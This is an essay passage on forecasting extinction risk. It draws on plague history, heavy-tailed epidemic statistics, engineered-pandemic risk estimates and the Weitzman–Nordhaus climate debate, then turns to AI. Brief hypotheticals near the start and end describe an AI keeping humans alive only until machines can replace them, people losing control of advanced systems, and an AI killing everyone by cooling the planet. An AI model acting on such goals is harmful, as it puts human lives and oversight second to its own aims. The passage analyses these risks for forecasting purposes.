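A pathogen that kills quickly has less time to spread. *Attenuation of virulence in Yersinia pestis across three plague pandemics* (Sidhu, Mas Fiol and colleagues, 2025) examines plague strains that had lost copies of a gene called *pla*. In mice, this loss made bubonic plague less deadly, but not the forms that infect the lungs or blood. The paper suggests that milder strains had an advantage after plague had killed so many rodents that the survivors lived in scattered groups. According to Institut Pasteur's *The plague bacillus became less virulent* (2025), the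 drop in virulence prolonged two pandemics.

A pathogen's need for living hosts gives people little protection, because a disease that can live in another species could kill every human and still survive. Popular Science's *How the bubonic plague has survived for centuries* quotes a description of humans as "accidental victims" of an epidemic among rats, and reports that the milder strains later died out. An AI that needed people to run power stations would have a reason to keep some of them alive, but only until machines could do the work.

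### Diseases that have wiped out other species

Disease has probably driven some animal species to extinction. Maclear's rat, which lived only on Christmas Island, died out around 1900, soon after ships brought black rats that carried a parasite. A fungus that attacks the skin of frogs and other amphibians has done far more damage. The ecologist Ben Scheele and his colleagues estimated in 2019 that it had contributed to the decline of at least 501 species, 90 of them presumed extinct, though other researchers questioned the evidence for many of these. The fungus can live on species that tolerate it, so it can keep infecting a vulnerable species until none are left.

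Such extinctions seem to be uncommon. In 2006 Katherine Smith and her colleagues counted 833 recorded extinctions since 1500 and found that disease had played a part in 31, or just under 4%. The true share could be higher, since in most cases nobody looked for disease. But 4% is the share of extinctions that involved disease. A forecaster would need to know the share of epidemics that ended in extinction, which is surely much smaller.

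Many of the lost species lived on one island or in a few streams. Humans live on every inhabited continent and can isolate themselves once they know about an infection. *Extinction of the human species* concludes that humans differ so much from other species that we have no similar extinctions to draw on. The animal cases do show that disease can wipe out a whole species.

### What the record of epidemics can support

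Cirillo and Taleb examined 72 epidemics between 429 BC and 2020 that each killed at least 1,000 people. They concluded that the death tolls have a very heavy tail, meaning that enormous epidemics are much less rare than the ordinary ones would suggest. In the tail, the chance that an epidemic kills at least x people is roughly:

P(deaths ≥ x) = constant × x^(−1/ξ)

Cirillo and Taleb estimated ξ at 1.62. With that value, an epidemic ten times as deadly is only about four times as rare. A ξ above 1 implies an infinite average death toll, but a disease can't kill more people than exist, so they adjusted the curve to limit death tolls to the world's population of 7.7 billion. The average for epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths then came to 20.1 million, compared with 13.9 million in the raw data. ξ stayed above 1 when they changed each death toll by up to 20% or removed up to seven epidemics.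 *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020), which Taleb co-wrote, infers that pandemics are a source of existential risk.

With a tail like this, one event can dominate an average. *Natural Spillover Risk and Disease Outbreaks* criticises a much-cited estimate of 3.3 million pandemic deaths a year because the 1918 flu alone raised it almost tenfold.

In *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, Corral (2020) reanalysed the same 72 epidemics and found that a log-normal curve, whose tail eventually gets thinner, fits them just as well. To show how much the choice of curve matters, he calculated the expected final death toll of COVID-19 when it had killed about one million people.

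| Method | Expected final death toll |
|---|---|
| Average of 18 past epidemics that reached a million deaths | 21 million |
| Log-normal curve | 109 million |
| Heavy-tailed curve without a population limit | Infinite |

Estimates of the actual toll range from 19 to 35 million, according to Dattani. Corral offered his figures only as a mathematical exercise, so the simple average may match the toll closely by luck.

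Corral also thinks the list is badly incomplete. For the 750 years after a smallpox epidemic in Japan in 735, it contains only the Black Death. It also omits ten Spanish epidemics that each killed more than 10,000 people. Removing epidemics from the list at random, as Cirillo and Taleb did, can't correct for those that were never on it. Corral's criticism weakens their evidence for a particular curve, but he agrees that the risk could be enormous under that curve or the alternative.

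Neither curve can give a reliable probability of extinction. Cirillo and Taleb's adjusted formula implies that about 15% of epidemics that killed at least half of humanity would leave fewer than 5,000 people. If their original curve stopped abruptly at the world's population, the share would be less than one in a million. The data can't show which is right, because even the deadliest epidemic on the list killed only about 35% of humanity. Forecasts of smaller pandemics are more reliable. Simulations in *Estimated future mortality* (2023) put the chance of another pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 at 2–3% a year.

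Earlier researchers had argued that enormous natural pandemics must be rare because hardly any have happened. Manheim (2018), in *Questioning Estimates of Natural Pandemic Risk*, replied that their probability is more uncertain than this suggests, because the historical data are subject to selection bias and the risk changes over time. Thomas's argument about the anthropic shadow answers part of the objection about selection bias, but not the one about changing risk. Air travel can spread a disease faster than medieval ships could, and vaccines and antibiotics can save people who would once have died.

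### Pathogens that people design

The natural record, including the limits that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues drew from it, is an even weaker guide to engineered pathogens. Natural selection favours pathogens that spread, whether or not they kill. Someone who wanted to kill as many people as possible could try to combine a high death rate with a long delay before symptoms, then release the result in many cities at once. Biology might make that combination very difficult, but the absence of such a disease in nature doesn't prove that nobody could build one. Ord estimates that engineered pandemics pose 300 times the existential risk of natural ones, according to *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?*.

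Researchers have begun to compile a separate record of accidents and attacks. One list, in *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, covers only events that became public. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* starts from an estimate that research on especially dangerous pathogens in the United States has a 0.002–0.1% chance each year of causing a pandemic by accident. It doubles this to include deliberate misuse, then multiplies by four because the United States does about a quarter of such research. This gives a worldwide chance of 0.016–0.8% a year, a range in which the highest estimate is 50 times the lowest.

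That range is for a pandemic of any severity. The study behind the calculation estimated that an escaped flu virus could kill between 4 million and 80 million people, at most about 1% of humanity. To estimate the risk of extinction from that, a forecaster has to guess how much deadlier a designed pathogen could be and whether isolated groups could avoid it. She would have to guess how deadly it could be even if the worst possible pathogen could kill only a billion people. Whether isolated groups could avoid it matters mainly for extinction, as with nuclear winter.

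## The analogy with climate change

Forecasters know far more about the climate than about engineered diseases. Physicists have understood since the 19th century that carbon dioxide traps heat that Earth would otherwise lose to space, and scientists can measure the gas directly. In *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2011), the economist Martin Weitzman cites air bubbles in Antarctic ice that show carbon dioxide stayed below 300 parts per million for 800,000 years. It had passed 390 when he wrote, and it is above 420 today.

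Climate forecasts also have a good record. In 2020 the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather and his colleagues checked 17 projections of global temperature made between 1970 and 2007. Ten matched the warming that followed, and 14 did once the team corrected for wrong guesses about emissions.

The team could make that correction because climate scientists separate what people will emit from how the climate will respond. They choose several paths that emissions might take, known as emission scenarios, and calculate the warming for each. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Climate Endgame*, cite these projections:

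| What countries do | Warming by 2100 |
|---|---|
| Continue on their course at the time | 2.1–3.9 °C |
| Keep all their promises for 2030 | 1.9–3.0 °C |
| Meet all their long-term targets too | 1.7–2.6 °C |

The ranges overlap partly because scientists are unsure how strongly the climate will respond. They also disagree about which emissions scenario to treat as the default. Kemp and colleagues note that the highest scenario in common use had so far been the closest match to cumulative emissions, but that cheaper renewable energy and new policies could change this.

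### Forty years of work on one number

Climate sensitivity is the warming that would eventually follow if carbon dioxide in the air doubled. In 1979 an American committee led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated it at 1.5–4.5 °C. The later figures come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research.

| Year | Range | Best estimate |
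|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 1.5–4.5 °C | 3 °C |
| 2007 | 2–4.5 °C | 3 °C |
| 2013 | 1.5–4.5 °C | None given |
| 2021 | 2.5–4 °C | 3 °C |

Scientists took 42 years, from 1979 to 2021, to halve the width of the estimated range for climate sensitivity, the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide. The IPCC widened the range in 2013, partway through that period. The best estimate is the same as in 1979, and decades of satellite data and faster computers mainly gave scientists better reasons to trust it.

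Progress was slow partly because of feedbacks. Doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by only about 1.2 °C if nothing else changed. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and melting ice exposes darker ground and sea, which absorb more sunlight. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, gives the standard formula, in which g is the combined strength of the feedbacks:

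sensitivity = 1.2 / (1 − g)

| g | Sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2 °C |
| 0.5 | 2.4 °C |
| 0.6 | 3 °C |
| 0.7 | 4 °C |
| 0.8 | 6 °C |
| 0.9 | 12 °C |

If scientists think g is 0.6, they overestimate sensitivity by 1 °C if g is really 0.4, but underestimate it by 3 °C if g is really 0.8. High sensitivities are therefore much harder to rule out than low ones. Kemp and colleagues put the chance of a sensitivity above 4.5 °C at 18%, but this looks too high, since the IPCC's 2021 report gave at least a 90% chance that sensitivity is between 2 and 5 °C.

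### Weitzman's argument about the worst cases

Weitzman argued that when data are limited, extreme warming is more probable than a simple calculation suggests. Suppose a forecaster's best estimate of climate sensitivity is 3 °C and her errors follow a bell curve. If she knows that the standard deviation, a measure of her typical error, is 1.5 °C, the chance of a sensitivity above 9 °C is about 1 in 30,000. If she thinks the standard deviation is equally likely to be 1 °C or 2 °C, the chance is about 1 in 1,500, almost all of it from the possibility that the standard deviation is 2 °C.

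Weitzman showed that a forecast has a fat tail if the typical error could be any size and the forecaster has to estimate it from a limited number of observations. In a fat tail, probability falls slowly as values become more extreme. More data make the tail thinner, but few observations are of extremes. To show how much this matters, he compared two curves that match at moderate values.

| Sensitivity of at least | Fat-tailed curve | Bell curve |
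|---|---|---|
| 3 °C | 50% | 50% |
| 4.5 °C | 15% | 15% |
| 6 °C | 6% | 2% |
| 10 °C | 1.4% | 0.00007% |

At 10 °C the two curves differ by a factor of 20,000. Weitzman called the exercise "little more than conjectural speculation". The IPCC's newer range would lower the figures in both columns for high values, but it would not show which curve has the right shape.

The next step is to estimate the damage from warming. In a well-known model by the economist William Nordhaus, 10 °C of warming would reduce world output by only 19%. If the economy grew by 2% a year for 200 years, output would be 44 times today's level with that warming and 55 times without it. Weitzman found this hard to believe. He cited a study which found that, with 11–12 °C of warming, more than half of today's population would live in places where, at least once a year, heat and humidity would kill a person after about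 six hours of exposure. He acknowledged that Nordhaus had never meant his damage formula for such temperatures, and that nobody knows the right one.

Expected loss is the probability of each outcome multiplied by its damage, added up over all outcomes. On Weitzman's fat-tailed curve, a climate sensitivity above 12 °C is about one-eighth as likely as one above 6 °C. The extreme cases therefore add less and less to the total unless damage rises at least eightfold each time the temperature doubles. If it rises more than eightfold, the expected loss depends mainly on conditions that nobody has observed.

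Under Weitzman's assumptions, the expected loss is infinite, a result he called the dismal theorem. He didn't take the infinity literally. Any limit on how bad the outcome can be makes the expected loss finite, but its size then depends on that limit, which is something like the value of civilisation or of all human life.

Other economists also found that the tail matters. Quiggin (2018), in *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, attributes about half or more of the expected loss to outcomes with a probability of 5% or less. Dietz (2011), in *High impact, low probability?*, put fat-tailed probability distributions into a climate-economy model and found that estimates of the loss depended strongly on them. The estimates could also depend on the weight he gave to future generations.

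### Nordhaus's reply

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, agreed that extreme events can be important but thought the theorem needed very strong assumptions. One is that losing all consumption would be infinitely bad. If it were, people should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid, however tiny the chance of a hit. Societies accept very small risks when preventing them would be ruinously expensive.

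Nordhaus also objected to Weitzman's probabilities. In 2009 Weitzman put the chance of eventual warming above 10 °C at 5%, and above 20 °C at 1%, while calling these numbers "unbelievably crude". He began by averaging the upper limits from 22 studies. Nordhaus pointed out that this ignores the combined evidence from independent studies. If one study has 10 observations and another has 10,000, combining their data gives a much tighter limit than averaging their two limits.

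Nordhaus then used a 400,000-year Antarctic ice record to argue that climate sensitivity can't be much above 12 °C. Temperature and carbon dioxide rose and fell together over that time. Because warming also releases carbon dioxide, the correlation overstates how much warming the gas causes, so it gives an upper limit. That limit is still high enough to allow a disaster, and it depends on the climate responding to high temperatures much as it did during the ice ages, which is one of the things Weitzman doubted.

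To assess damage, Nordhaus looked at economic collapses in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Severe declines were common, but the worst ones were not frequent enough to produce an infinite expected loss unless people were unusually averse to risk. This evidence has the same weakness as the evidence from Europe's recovery after the Black Death, because a collapsing country could still trade with others or receive aid.

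Nordhaus's strongest point is that Weitzman's theorem doesn't compare policies. If no policy could prevent the worst outcome, that outcome gives no reason to prefer one policy to another, however bad it is. Nordhaus answers the claim that the expected loss is infinite, but not the more modest claim that rare outcomes may account for much of the expected loss. In *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), he found no universal rule for when economists should use standard cost-benefit analysis. Corey Dethier thinks Nordhaus and Weitzman disagree less about the evidence than about which possibilities people should consider when they make decisions.

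### Have scientists neglected the worst outcomes?

Kemp and colleagues argued in 2022 that scientists knew too little about how climate change could kill a large share of humanity. They cited an analysis of IPCC reports which found that warming of 3 °C or more got less coverage than its probability warranted. Of 2,143 papers on climate and health in one review, only 189 discussed extreme effects or wider breakdowns such as famine and war. Kemp and colleagues suggested several reasons for this lack of research: governments had set targets of 1.5 and 2 °C, complex risks are hard to study, and climate scientists try not to seem alarmist.

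They named famine, extreme weather, war and disease as the most likely causes of mass death, and wanted researchers to study how one could lead to another. Climate change could also make it harder for people to recover from a separate disaster, such as a nuclear war. Some of the physical surprises they described are very uncertain. In one simulation, large banks of low cloud break up at carbon dioxide levels that the world could approach by 2100, adding about 8 °C of warming.

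Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie agreed in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated* that catastrophic outcomes deserve study, but argued that scientists and the public already gave them priority. They warned that exaggerating the likelihood of catastrophe is also dangerous. Kemp and colleagues answered in *Reply to Burgess et al* that counting studies that assume high emissions is a poor way to measure research on catastrophe. This is a good reply, because even a study that assumes very high emissions may not examine how many people would die.

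In *Are we focusing too little on a climate apocalypse?*, Pielke also disputed the claims that the world was on track for up to 3.9 °C of warming and that scientists should emphasise catastrophe to motivate political action. The climate scientist Kim Cobb told the Associated Press (2022) that people tend to dismiss talk of extinction as "doomsday mongering". Tim Lenton, one of Kemp's co-authors, replied that research might rule out some of the worst scenarios, which would be a reason to be more cheerful.

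### Is severity itself the problem?

Climate change is a good test of whether severity makes forecasting harder, because scientists use the same physics for mild and extreme outcomes. Their forecasts get weaker as the outcomes get worse. They can give a tested range for moderate warming, but for 10 °C Weitzman could offer only two curves that differ enormously. For deaths on a global scale, Kemp and colleagues describe possible causes but give no probability of extinction, and they call the risks difficult to quantify even with models.

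But the worse outcomes are also further from anything scientists have observed, and they depend on more steps. The formula for climate sensitivity would leave high values just as uncertain if warming were harmless. Nobody could predict rainfall in Spain after 8 °C of warming with much confidence, even if it didn't affect anyone's survival.

Most of the difficulty of forecasting human extinction from climate change also applies to forecasting lesser catastrophes. *Climate Endgame* defines a global catastrophe as the loss of a quarter of humanity along with severe disruption of systems such as food supply. To estimate the chance of that, a forecaster has to predict harvests, trade and wars in a climate that no society has experienced. To estimate the chance of extinction, she would also have to judge whether people could survive in the coolest remaining places.

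If Kemp and colleagues are right that scientists fear seeming alarmist, severity itself may discourage research on the worst cases. It also makes errors in estimating small probabilities more harmful. If humanity could survive even the worst outcome of 10 °C of warming, the expected loss would be lower, but the chance of reaching 10 °C would be the same unless people tried less hard to prevent it.

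### What changes when the threat is AI

Weitzman included "runaway computer systems" in a list of possible catastrophes, and Nordhaus mentioned "robotic enslavement", but neither analysed them. Anyone who applies climate methods to AI has to deal with several differences between the two problems.

Carbon dioxide builds up over decades, and Weitzman thought that 10 °C of warming would probably take several centuries. Forecasters can check their projections each decade and revise them. AI could change much faster, so a forecaster who expects a similar warning period may predict a disaster too late and overestimate people's chance of correcting mistakes. The comparison could also make her too pessimistic, because the planet stays warm for centuries after emissions stop, whereas a company can withdraw a dangerous AI model within hours if nobody has copied it.

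Climate scientists agree that carbon dioxide warms the planet and disagree about how much, whereas AI researchers disagree about whether people would lose control of advanced systems at all. The top of the IPCC's latest range for climate sensitivity is 1.6 times the bottom. According to *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of the probability of extinction from AI in the XPT ranged from 0.25% to 12%, a factor of 48. These figures measure different things, and experts might disagree just as widely about extinction from climate change. Still, the essay reports that the forecasters relied on speculation instead of quantitative models. One suggestion was that an AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

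A forecaster who models her AI forecast on a climate projection, with a best estimate and a modest range around it, will therefore probably make the range too narrow. Weitzman's argument is also harder to apply to AI. He started with measurements that showed roughly where the middle of the curve was, and asked how far the tail might extend. Nobody has comparable measurements of the danger from AI, so catastrophe might belong in the tail or in the middle.

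Climate scientists can add up emissions in tonnes and define a path on which nobody tries to reduce them. The danger from AI has no such measure. Computing power is the nearest candidate, but two systems trained with the same amount could differ greatly in what they can do and how safe they are. There is also no realistic path on which nobody works on AI safety. A forecaster who leaves all such work out of her baseline will probably overestimate the risk, while one who includes safeguards that nobody ends up building will underestimate it. Two forecasters could also seem to disagree about the technology when they have only assumed different baselines.

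Governments may also respond differently to AI than to climate change. A country that cuts its emissions pays the full cost, while the benefits go to the whole world and largely to people not yet born, so each country is tempted to leave the work to others. Some people who study AI risk expect governments to treat AI more like nuclear weapons. If a series of worsening accidents showed leaders that AI could kill them and destroy their countries, as nuclear war could, they would have selfish reasons to stop using the most dangerous systems.

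This argument depends on leaders recognising the danger in time, and an AI system might seem safe and profitable until it caused a disaster. The choice of comparison can change a forecast considerably. Suppose a disaster has a 20% chance if governments do nothing, and a strong response would prevent three-quarters of such disasters. If a forecaster thinks of nuclear deterrence and gives an 80% chance of a strong response, the risk of disaster is 8%. If she thinks of emissions and gives a strong response only a 20% chance, the risk is 17%.

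Leaders who expect a disaster to kill mainly people in other countries may let others pay to prevent it, but they don't have that option if it would kill everyone. Their response to a threat of extinction could therefore be easier to predict than their response to a survivable disaster, provided they believe the warning before the disaster happens.
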